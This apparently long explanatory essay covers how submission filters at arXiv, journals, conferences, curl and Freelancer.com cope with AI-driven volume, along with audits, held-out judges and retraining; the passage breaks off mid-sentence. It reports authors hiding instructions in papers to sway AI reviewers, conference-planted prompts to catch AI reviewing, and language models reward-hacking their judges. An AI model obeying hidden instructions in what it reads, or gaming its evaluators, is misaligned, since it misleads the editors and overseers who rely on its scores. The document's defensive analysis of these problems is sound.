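A cap limits volume without requiring anyone to judge quality or pay. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted at most two new submissions per person per calendar month, in all subjects. According to The Insider, declined papers count towards the limit because they take up moderators' time too, and a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. A rule from 2024 allows three active submissions at a time.

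*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for the cap. There was once a practical limit to how fast anyone could write independent papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people far above it. AI tools have made that limit uncertain. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out a reasonable rate. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports Dietterich as adding that weak papers from a few prolific authors delay good ones by days or weeks.

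arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, 4.4 per cent more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by about 1 per cent. One month's total cannot show how many submissions the cap prevented, because nobody knows how many would have arrived without it.

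Co-authors can also get around the cap by splitting the uploads among themselves, so five people who write together can still post ten papers a month. On the blog In the Dark, telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed this gap in its own rule. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator (the researcher who leads a project), and an application with several principal investigators counts towards each one's limit. NIH announced the rule in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), after finding that one investigator had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. It said AI tools might explain such numbers. It also said that relatively few investigators submit more than six applications a year, so the limit will stop extreme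 cases but is unlikely to reduce the total much.

Even a small reduction in submissions can shorten delays when reviewers are near their limit. Bhargava and colleagues model a journal's average response time as 1/(capacity − submissions). A journal that can handle 100 papers a month would take three days to respond if it received 90, six days if it received 95 and a month if it received 99. Real reviews take longer than this simple model predicts, but the steep rise near capacity is a standard result about queues. *Management Science*, which published the article, received 22 per cent more submissions in 2025 than in 2024.

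Caps mainly burden honest people who produce a lot. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record each month now depends on how much time arXiv's volunteer moderators have. She argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory may get from a question to a result in days, with people still choosing the questions and judging the results. Her objection is strongest for a preprint server, whose purpose is to make work public quickly. It is weaker for a conference with a fixed number of places, which has to turn most papers away anyway.

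A cap can also improve the submissions, because authors have to choose. Suppose each author has five drafts and knows which are best. If quality follows a bell curve and each author submits only the top two, those papers average 0.83 standard deviations above the mean of all five. A yearly limit encourages this selection more than arXiv's monthly one, since an author who is over the monthly limit can wait and submit the rest later.

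### Denominator gaming

Flooding a conference with worthless papers can also help someone whose own papers are genuine, because many conferences accept roughly the same share of submissions every year. NeurIPS accepted an average of 25.5 per cent between 2021 and 2025, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point, according to Shan and colleagues. A conference that accepts 25 per cent of submissions takes one paper out of four. If someone adds eight worthless papers, it has to take three out of 12. Reviewers reject the worthless ones, so three of the original four get in.

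Shan and colleagues call this denominator gaming. If the conference accepts a share α of everything, and reviewers reject all of the added papers, the acceptance rate for genuine papers becomes

α × (1 + added papers / genuine papers).

In the example, this is 25 per cent × (1 + 8/4) = 75 per cent. The genuine papers have not improved, so the conference is accepting work it would otherwise have turned down.

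Shan and colleagues present this as a potential threat and report no case of someone doing it deliberately. At a large conference the attacker would gain little. If the conference accepts 25 per cent of submissions, adding 1,000 fake papers to 10,000 genuine ones would raise the acceptance rate for genuine papers to 27.5 per cent. An attacker with ten genuine papers would gain a quarter of an acceptance on average, and strangers would get nearly all of the other extra acceptances. The same arithmetic applies without an attacker, so if AI tools double the number of weak submissions and the acceptance rate stays the same, the standard for acceptance falls.

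A triage filter that passes a fixed share of submissions has this weakness. Passing a fixed number removes it, because extra submissions no longer create extra places. Shan and colleagues likewise propose that conferences commit in advance to a range for the number of acceptances. In an unusually strong year, the venue would have to reject good papers it would normally accept. A range with some room at the top reduces this problem, as long as the venue ignores the number of submissions when deciding how much of that room to use.

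### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Authors often know which of their papers is the best, and *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers* (Weijie Su, 2021) proposes a way to use this knowledge in a filter. An author with several submissions ranks them, and the organizers adjust the review scores to fit that order while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose an author's first, second and third choices receive 6, 4 and 5. The last two scores contradict the ranking, so both become 4.5.

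Su proves that an author does best by ranking their papers honestly under certain conditions, mainly that an extra point on a high score is worth at least as much to them as an extra point on a low one. Such an author prefers the scores of good and poor papers to be far apart, and a false ranking tends to pull them together.

A strict cut-off violates this condition. Suppose an author's better paper scores 7 and the weaker one scores 4, with a cut-off at 5. If the author ranks them honestly, the scores don't change and one paper passes. If the author ranks the weaker paper first, both scores become 5.5, their average, and both papers pass. A lottery weakens the incentive to misrank. If all the scores lie inside the lottery band and each point adds the same chance of passing, averaging two scores leaves the author's expected number of passes unchanged.

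Su and colleagues tested the idea at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. They collected 1,342 authors' rankings of 2,592 submissions, and the adjusted scores predicted other reviewers' scores better than the raw ones. The rankings did not affect decisions, so these authors had no reason to lie. The researchers recommend starting with low-risk uses, such as helping senior organizers find decisions that need another look.

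Rankings don't correct for an author who has rewritten all of their papers equally well, because they show only the papers' order. They also add no information about an author who submits a single paper. When co-authors disagree, the order may reflect seniority more than quality, and a student's joint paper could be rejected because the supervisor ranked it last, even if the reviewers would have accepted it.

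## Recognizing a filter that is failing: journals, conferences, bug reports and hiring

People who complain about AI-generated submissions often treat three problems as one. The first is volume, which a simple count can show. The second is that a signal they rely on, such as a well-written cover letter, no longer predicts quality. Showing this requires records of how submissions turned out before and after the change. The third is that submitters game an automated filter. Proving this requires evidence, such as hidden instructions in a file, that they changed their work to raise the filter's score.

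| Case | More submissions | A signal that lost value | Proven gaming of an automated filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization Science, a management journal | Yes | Not the editors' judgement | No, editors do the screening |
| AI conferences in 2026 | Yes | Reviews, to some extent | Attempts, but no proof that they worked |
| curl, a software project | Yes, by its founder's account | Not measured | No, people did the screening |
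| Freelancer.com, a job marketplace | Yes | Yes, cover letters | No, the automatic ranking ignores the letters |

At many other venues, the only documented problem is volume. The 22 per cent rise at *Management Science* and arXiv's record months, for example, are evidence only of increased volume.

### A journal whose editors were not fooled

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions to Organization Science between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. They used the detector Pangram to estimate how much AI had contributed to each abstract. A check of about 230 full manuscripts suggested that abstracts are a reasonable guide to AI use in whole papers on average, though not in any single paper.

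The journal received 42 per cent more submissions from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. ChatGPT was already available for a year of the earlier period, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison. But the number of submissions with little or no AI writing fell over these years, so papers with more AI writing account for all the growth.

The table shows what happened to papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

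| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The papers with the most AI polish did much worse than those with the least, which suggests that the polish didn't fool experts. The editors probably didn't know how the papers had been written. The polished papers were also harder to read. On Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, their abstracts scored 1.3 standard deviations below those with the least AI polish. The formula is a crude measure of good writing, and the AI-written abstracts did better on some other measures, with fewer passive sentences and more specific detail.

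AI writing may not have caused the rejections. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, AI use no longer predicted the editors' decisions. People who write weaker papers may use AI more, and the study can't show how those papers would have done without it. Its results don't contradict the rewriting experiments, because those tested AI reviewers and this journal relies on people.

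The editors' judgement held up because the journal added more editors. It went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, and some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Nearly all of its published abstracts still show little or no AI writing, so someone who looked only at the published papers would not notice the strain on its editors.

The journal could save some of this work by automatically rejecting every abstract with an AI score above 30 per cent. Based on the table, that would remove a quarter of the submissions, but also 55 of the 485 papers that editors invited authors to revise. The saving also might not last. Gartenberg and colleagues warn that automatically rejecting papers based on AI scores would be premature and would invite gaming. They suggest using the scores only to flag papers for a closer look.

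### Conferences, where much of the evidence concerns reviewers

A detector labelled 21 per cent of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. That figure concerns reviewers, so it is not evidence that authors gamed anything.

Reviews seem to have lost some of their value as a signal. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews of different papers were, on a scale where 1 means identical in content and language. The AI-generated reviews averaged 0.486, slightly more than the 0.467 for the others. The difference was much larger when the researchers generated reviews themselves. Those by GPT-5.1 averaged 0.646, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. One stock phrase appeared in its reviews of 13.3 per cent of the papers, and wording that fits any paper gives an editor little information about a particular one.

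Gartenberg and colleagues also found that reviews at Organization Science with more AI writing paid more attention to theory and less to data, even after accounting for differences between papers and between reviewers. They found no sign that these reviews changed editors' decisions, but the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the study rules out only a large effect.

According to Baumann and colleagues, respondents in AAAI's 2026 pilot preferred its official AI reviews to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. These ratings are good evidence that the reviews were useful, but not that the system resists gaming, because the reviews carried no score for authors to raise.

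The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 per cent of its submissions, because reviewers violated its rules on AI. Some had agreed not to use language models and then used them anyway. *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the organizers caught them by hiding instructions in every submitted paper that told a language model to put certain phrases in its review. The method flagged about 1 per cent of all reviews. It probably missed reviewers who rewrote the model's text before submitting it, so actual use was likely higher.

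NeurIPS set the same trap in 2026, and it made authors look as if they were gaming the review. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover found the hidden instructions when he converted a paper to a Word document, and he rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had put them there. He withdrew the objection after finding similar text in a second paper. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she was reviewing. The organizers told reviewers who asked not to penalize the papers, but reviewers who didn't ask may have penalized them.

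Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to get favourable AI reviews, as The Transmitter notes. The known cases show that authors tried to game the review process, but not how many papers got through as a result. At a conference that bans AI reviewing, there is no official filter to fool, so such instructions target reviewers who break the ban.

### Bug reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over networks. From April 2019 the project paid for reports of security faults through HackerOne, a company that runs such bounty programmes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

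Stenberg blamed a constant stream of worthless AI-generated reports, some of which took a long time to disprove. He also thought many reporters were acting in bad faith, exaggerating their findings and arguing at length to defend them. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty money for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

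Stenberg estimated that every report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. The curl project received eight worthless reports in one week, which adds up to between 12 and 96 person-hours. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

Stenberg first tried easier remedies. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next day. Reporters' reputations on HackerOne didn't help either. The false answers on the form are a small but clear case of submitters gaming a rule, and they show that a declaration is of little use when lying has no penalty. But people assessed curl's reports, so this was not gaming of an automated filter.

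Rejecting everything made with AI would have been a mistake. When the bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg says the mix of reports improved around March 2026, and he describes the situation since then as chaotic but of high quality. The improvement came soon after the payments stopped, while AI models were also improving, so it's hard to know how much each contributed.

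An operator in curl's position would need different help before and after that change. While most reports are bad, a filter that requires a working exploit saves the experts a great deal of time. Once most are good, even a perfect filter can't shorten the queue much, and the project needs more people to fix faults or a way to handle the most dangerous ones first.

### Cover letters after AI writing tools

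The best evidence of a signal losing its value comes from hiring. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on how well it addressed the particular job.

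| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result, per point of letter score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

The first row covers the whole period after ChatGPT's release, and the other three cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024. A "better letter" scores one standard deviation higher, and its value is the price cut that would have improved an applicant's chances as much. That value fell by 42 per cent. The last row covers only people who were hired, because nobody knows how well the others would have done.

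The letters had been informative because tailoring one took time. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more specific letters and, if hired, tended to do the job better. After AI tools arrived, time spent still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the letters. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

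To estimate the possible effect of losing this signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT. In their model, letter scores have a correlation of 0.55 with a freelancer's ability, while the other information employers see, such as reputation and country, explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. When they simulated the same market without letters, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers were still slightly better off overall, by less than 1 per cent, because a 5 per cent fall in average wages more than offset the weaker hires.

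These figures describe a market in which letters carry no information and employers find nothing to replace them. They are closer to a worst case than to a measurement of what happened, because employers still placed some value on a good letter in 2024.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform around April 2023, when it introduced its AI writing tool. The study measured tailoring by how closely the words in a letter matched those in the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and being contacted by the employer fell by 51.8 per cent. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, as you would expect if employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Freelancers who had written the most tailored letters before the launch gained the least from the tool.

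Employers partly switched to relying on reputation, and the correlation between a freelancer's reputation score and being contacted rose by 22 per cent. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it puts good newcomers at a disadvantage. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or the number of jobs completed, though their data end five months after the launch.

These freelancers were writing for employers, not gaming an automated filter. Freelancer.com does rank applications automatically, but mostly by reputation and past performance, and it ignores the text of the letter. Both studies also cover the same platform, so they don't show that the same thing happened in ordinary hiring. *Labor market signals* (2026) offers some evidence from field experiments elsewhere. AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but it didn't get them more interviews,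 because it mainly improved the standard passages recruiters care less about.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Nobody in these cases observed a filter while it was failing, but an operator can watch for four signs of failure. Each sign can also appear when nobody is gaming the filter.

**The average score rises from one round to the next, but experts rate the queue no higher than before.** Something close to this happened on Freelancer.com, where letter scores rose by almost half but were no longer linked to good work.

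The innocent explanation is that one of the two scales has changed. A company may have updated the model behind the AI reviewer, so that the same paper now scores higher. Or experts may grade each paper relative to the rest of its batch, so their average would stay flat even if every paper improved. Rescoring old submissions with the AI reviewer tests the first explanation, and mixing a few of them into the experts' pile tests the second.

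**Submissions will tend to grow more alike** when authors revise with the same models and aim at the same score, as papers did when Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite them. An operator can track this by measuring the average similarity between submissions in each round.

But papers also become more alike when a topic becomes fashionable, a venue introduces a template, or many authors correct their English with the same tool. Comparing papers on the same topic rules out the first explanation. A filter can also be failing when submissions don't converge. On Freelancer.com, the standard deviation of letter scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, but the differences between letters were no longer very informative.

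**Scores bunch just above the cut-off.** If raising a score takes effort, authors stop once they expect to pass. Suppose the cut-off is 6 and 110 papers score within a quarter of a point of it. If nobody is aiming for 6, about 55 should score above it and 55 below, give or take 10. If 75 score above it, chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, a tendency to give round scores is a likely cause of bunching at the cut-off. An AI reviewer may give many papers exactly 6 whatever their authors do, so the operator should check whether scores bunched there before anyone knew the cut-off. Honest authors can also cause bunching if the venue lets them test a draft and they add what was missing. Gaming may not cause any bunching, because authors who can't see their scores don't know when they have reached the cut-off, and those who can rewrite a paper for a few cents have little reason to stop there.

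**Experts overrule the filter more often.** This is the most direct sign of a failing filter, because experts are judging more of what it passes to be poor, but it can have other causes. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, experts rejected 53 per cent of the queue at first and 78 per cent after 2,000 more poor submissions arrived, although nobody had gamed the filter and its error rates had not changed. The experts may also have become stricter or been replaced by a new group.

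To tell gaming from a growing number of poor submissions, the operator again needs expert judgements on some of the rejected ones.

A fall in how often experts overrule the filter can also be a bad sign. If language models write a fifth of a conference's reviews, some of the supposedly expert judgments may be biased toward the same features as the filter's. They would then match the filter's decisions more often, even on papers written to score well on it.

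## Auditing the filter and renewing it

Nobody reads the submissions that a filter rejects, so its operator has no record of how much good work it turns away. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge released them, so its records cannot show how many jailed defendants would have returned.

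Medicine has a related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test. The error can be large. The filter in the earlier example passed 80 of 100 good papers. Suppose experts read every paper that passed, plus 20 rejected papers whose authors appealed, and find that 2 of the 20 are good. The operator then knows of 82 good papers, 80 of which passed, and would estimate the filter's sensitivity (the share of good submissions that pass) at 98 per cent instead of 80.

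Statisticians often correct for such gaps by giving more weight to cases that had little chance of entering the sample. For an exact estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires that every case have some chance of a known outcome and that this chance depend only on recorded information. A strict cut-off breaks the first requirement, because a paper that scores below it has no chance of being read. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, suggest using experts' consistent decisions to help fill in missing outcomes. That doesn't help here, because the filter made the rejections and the operator wants to test the filter's judgement.

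*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, where an experiment may be unacceptable. But reading a rejected paper harms nobody, so the operator of a filter can pick some at random to read.

### A random audit, step by step

1. Decide what counts as a good submission before anyone reads the sample.

2. After the filter has scored everything, draw submissions by chance from both the passed and the rejected ones. Record each submission's chance of selection.

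3. Hide the filter's scores and mix the audited rejects into the experts' ordinary reading, so that nobody can tell which papers the filter rejected. The experts should not use an AI reviewer, because it may share the filter's errors.

4. Ask a second expert to read any rejected paper that the first one calls good.

5. Weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the operator drew one paper in ten, each audited paper stands for ten.

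Suppose a filter passes 2,000 of 12,000 papers.

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 200 | 300 |
| Judged good | 80 | 6 |
| Weight of each | 10 | 33.3 |
| Estimated good papers | 800 | 200 |

The 12,000 papers therefore include about 1,000 good ones. The filter passes 800 of these, a sensitivity of 80 per cent. It also passes 1,200 of the 11,000 poor papers, a false-pass rate of 11 per cent. Lift (the share of good papers in the queue divided by their share among all papers) is 40 / 8.3, or 4.8. An operator who forgot the weights would count 80 passes among 86 good papers and report a sensitivity of 93 per cent.

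Six good papers in a sample of 300 rejects is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. That interval corresponds to about 70 to 430 good papers in the full pool of 10,000 rejects. If the filter passed 800 good papers, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 65 to 92 per cent.

Halving the interval takes about four times as many audits, because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the operator audited 1,200 rejects and found 24 good papers, the interval for the share of good papers among rejects would run from about 1.3 to 3.0 per cent, and sensitivity would lie between about 73 and 86 per cent.

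Experts take two hours to read a paper, so reading the 2,000 passed papers takes 4,000 hours. Auditing 300 rejects adds 600 hours, or 15 per cent, and auditing 1,200 adds 2,400 hours, or 60 per cent. Auditing passed papers adds almost no work, since the experts would read them anyway. Auditing rejects is a slow way to find good papers, taking 100 hours for each one compared with 5 hours in the queue.

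Expert mistakes matter more among rejects than in the queue because so few rejects are good. If experts wrongly call 1 per cent of poor papers good, about 3 of the 6 rejects they call good will actually be poor. A second reading of those 6 papers takes only 12 hours. But it can't recover good papers that the first expert missed, so a few of the papers judged poor should get a second reading too.

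The operator can reduce the number of audits needed by sampling more heavily just below the cut-off, where good rejects are probably more common. Suppose 140 of the 200 good rejects are among the 2,000 papers nearest the cut-off. Auditing about one in 16 of those papers and one in 47 of the others still takes 300 audits, but it is as precise as a plain random sample of about 410. Every group should have some chance of selection, however low its scores, because the worst misjudgements may be among the lowest-scoring papers.

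Audits also help an operator tell gaming from a growing number of poor submissions. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, experts had time to read 170, and 2.4 per cent of the unread papers were good. After 2,000 more poor papers arrived, that share fell slightly to 2.2 per cent. When gaming raised the false-pass rate to 40 per cent with no extra papers, the share rose to 8.3 per cent, because gamed papers had taken the places of good ones. An audit of 300 unread papers would find about 7 good ones in each of the first two cases and about 25 in the third.

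### Tracking the gap to a held-out judge

An operator can use a held-out judge to watch for problems between audits. An AI judge as cheap as AAAI's AI reviewer could score a random sample of 1,000 submissions for under $1,000.

The operator uses a fixed set of old submissions to put the filter's and the judge's scores on a common scale, then tracks the average gap between them among the papers that pass. Some gap is expected even if nobody games the filter, because some papers pass through lucky scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the top 17 per cent pass, those papers average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on the filter's scale and 0.75 on the judge's. A gap of 0.75 is therefore normal, and a rise to 1.1 is a reason to bring the next audit forward.

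A held-out judge gradually loses its independence as the operator uses it. If the operator settles appeals with its scores, the papers that succeed will have features it scores highly, and other authors may copy them. If the operator tries 20 new prompts for the filter and keeps the one that agrees best with the judge, the filter picks up some of the judge's quirks. Submitters may happen to revise their papers with the same public model that the judge uses. The operator can keep a second judge in reserve, use it only once or twice a year, and never base a decision about an individual submission on it.

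A steady gap does not prove that the filter is sound, because the judge may make the same errors as the filter. Afrin and Shihab (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026) prove that nobody can detect shared errors from the AI scores alone. If every AI reviewer gives an extra point to papers that call their experiments "complementary", the scores look exactly as they would if those papers really were a point better. Only outside evidence, such as an expert's judgement or a reproduced exploit, can distinguish between the two explanations.

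Noise in the judge's scores can make AI reviewers' independent errors look correlated. An operator might estimate each reviewer's error by subtracting the judge's score from the reviewer's. If the judge scores a paper too low by chance, every reviewer's estimated error is then too high. Suppose five reviewers have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the judge's errors have a variance of 0.25. The reviewers' estimated errors will have a correlation of 0.2 when the true correlation is zero.

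Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two judges whose errors are unrelated. The operator calculates the reviewers' errors against each judge separately, then uses the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels out the judges' noise. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the judges work differently, as an exact verifier and an AI judge do and two closely related language models would not.

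### Why several AI reviewers are not several opinions

An operator can also average the scores of several AI reviewers, so that a submission has to please all of them. How much this helps depends on how far their errors are related. If J reviewers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

reviewers with unrelated errors.

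| AI reviewers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5 | 2 |

If AI reviewers' responses to wording have a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth at most two independent reviewers. In the earlier rewording example, an author who picked the best of 20 versions gained 0.93 points with one AI reviewer. The gain falls to 0.72 points with five such reviewers and to 0.66 with an unlimited number. Even in the unlimited case, the author could get back to 0.93 by trying about 150 versions.

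Some operators might flag papers on which the reviewers disagree. This can catch a paper that fools one reviewer, but not one that fools them all. Disagreement may not be a good way to choose papers for an audit either. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which picking training examples by disagreement among language reward models did no better than picking them at random.

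Experiments on training language models have shown the same limits since 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested groups of reward models, known as ensembles. They used a gold model in place of human judges, as Gao and colleagues had done. Ensembles helped, but in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi describe the improvement as limited. They also tried a more cautious rule, which uses the lowest score in the group.

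*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the last stage. Both kinds beat a single reward model, but neither stopped the gaming, because their members shared some errors. This suggests building a filter from different developers' models instead of giving one model several prompts.

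The problem persists with newer models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with several models judging its solutions. Training was smoother than when the model judged its own work. But the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell, while the judges' scores kept rising. The model had evidently learned habits that raised its scores with all of the judges.

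### When retraining settles and when it goes in circles

The natural response to a filter damaged by gaming is to retrain it on audited submissions, including the gamed ones. Authors then adapt to the new version, and the operator has to retrain again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this loop in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the data the next model learns from. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

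They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the largest change in the data that a one-unit change in the model can cause. β and γ describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. β limits how fast the loss's slope can change, and γ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, five rounds remove about 97 per cent of the distance or more. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

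Both outcomes occur in the earlier model of a gameable score, in which authors game more when the operator gives the score a higher weight w. If g measures how strongly authors respond to the weight, the weight that best fits the resulting data is 1 / (1 + g²w²). Retraining sets next year's weight to this value.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight when g = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
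| Weight when g = 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The weight settles at 0.68 when g is 1, as before, but eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13 when g is 3. A high weight encourages gaming, so the operator cuts the weight sharply. Authors then stop gaming the score, it looks reliable again, and the operator restores the weight. In the high-weight years, the average squared error is about five times what it would be if the operator ignored the score. In this model, the cycle appears when g exceeds 2.

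Smaller steps can end the cycle. If the operator moves only halfway to the new weight each year, the weight falls from 1.00 to 0.55, then 0.41, then 0.40, where it stays. The cycle also depends on authors gaming the score less when it has less weight. If rewriting is so easy that they do it whatever the weight, a single retraining is enough to settle the weight, but it may settle so low that the score is hardly worth using.

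Perdomo and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simulation based on 18,357 loan applicants. The applicants could alter three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. Real applicants may respond less predictably than the simulated ones, who all followed the same formula.

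A strict cut-off makes matters worse because a tiny change in the model can move many submissions across the line. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that a stable model may then not exist. They prove that an operator can still reach stability by keeping the successive versions and choosing one at random each time. On average, no other single model would do much better on the data that this mixture produces. Stability doesn't make the filter accurate. If gaming has removed most of the information from the submissions, every version may be poor. Old versions that authors already know how to beat also stay in use.

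*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for a different kind of influence. Hardt assumes that the outcome the model predicts is partly a fixed quality and partly an effect of the model's own score. This would happen if experts saw the filter's score and marked papers up because of it. If that effect has strength b, a suitable penalty of size d on large predictions multiplies the remaining error by b/(1 + d) each round. With b = 1.5, the error grows by half each round without a penalty and shrinks by a quarter with d = 1. In the second case, the model settles on a multiple of the fixed quality, so it ranks submissions correctly.

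This result does not generally apply when submitters game the filter, because their rewriting changes how much a given text reveals about quality. For example, a polished paper may be good evidence of careful work one year and no evidence the next. Hiding the scores from the experts is also simpler than correcting for the scores' influence on them.

### What repeated retraining achieved

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then optimized the language model against it.

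The reward models became harder to exploit. In the first round, optimizing beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats pushed the average gold score below zero, whereas with the best retrained versions the score stayed above zero. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

Training on the data from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest data or on a fixed-size sample from every round. Averaging the old and new reward models was not significantly better than using the newest one alone. However, when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, ensembles came close to pooling all the data.

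Older data can also do harm when people respond to the model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on data from the last two versions of the model converges in more cases than using only the latest. The guarantee is no better with five versions than with one, and it gets weaker beyond five. The two findings are compatible if the operator treats labels and proportions separately. An expert's judgement of an old paper is still correct, so the paper is worth keeping as an example. But the mix of papers has changed, so the operator should reweight the examples to match current submissions.

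Wolf and colleagues' most reliable method reset the language model to its original state before each round, removing the exploits it had learned against the previous reward model. No filter operator can reset authors this way. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest version of the model, using a sample of the data, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This was partly because the model's answers had become less varied, which may not happen with a crowd of authors. Still, authors remember what worked, so an operator should expect retraining to help less than it did in the experiment's best results.

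The new labels also have to come from people. Wang and colleagues warn that a language model and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots when they keep adapting to each other. An operator who let an AI judge label the gamed submissions would risk the same outcome.

### When to retrain, replace or draw at random

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The queue gets worse, but sensitivity and the false-pass rate hold steady | Keep the filter and limit submissions |
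| The false-pass rate rises or sensitivity falls, and a retrained version does well on new audits | Retrain |
| Retraining fails, or its benefit disappears by the next round | Replace what the filter checks |
| Lift is close to 1 | Choose submissions at random |

The operator should act only on changes larger than the audit's margin of error. With 300 audited rejects, a fall in estimated sensitivity from 80 to 75 per cent could easily be due to chance, and retraining in response to it would only give authors a new version to learn.

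Before retraining, the operator can train a trial version on two-thirds of the audited submissions and test it on the rest. If it does well, the filter's input still contains information that separates good papers from gamed ones. The operator should then check the new version on the next round's submissions, because those in the trial were written before authors could adapt to it.

If the trial fails, switching to another language model may not help for long, because much of the gain from rewriting carries over between models. The replacement should rely on different evidence, such as submitted code that the filter runs itself. An operator should also replace the filter if they have retrained it twice and lift recovered and then collapsed both times.

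Random selection finds as many good papers as the filter does when lift is 1. Above that, the number of extra good papers the filter finds is
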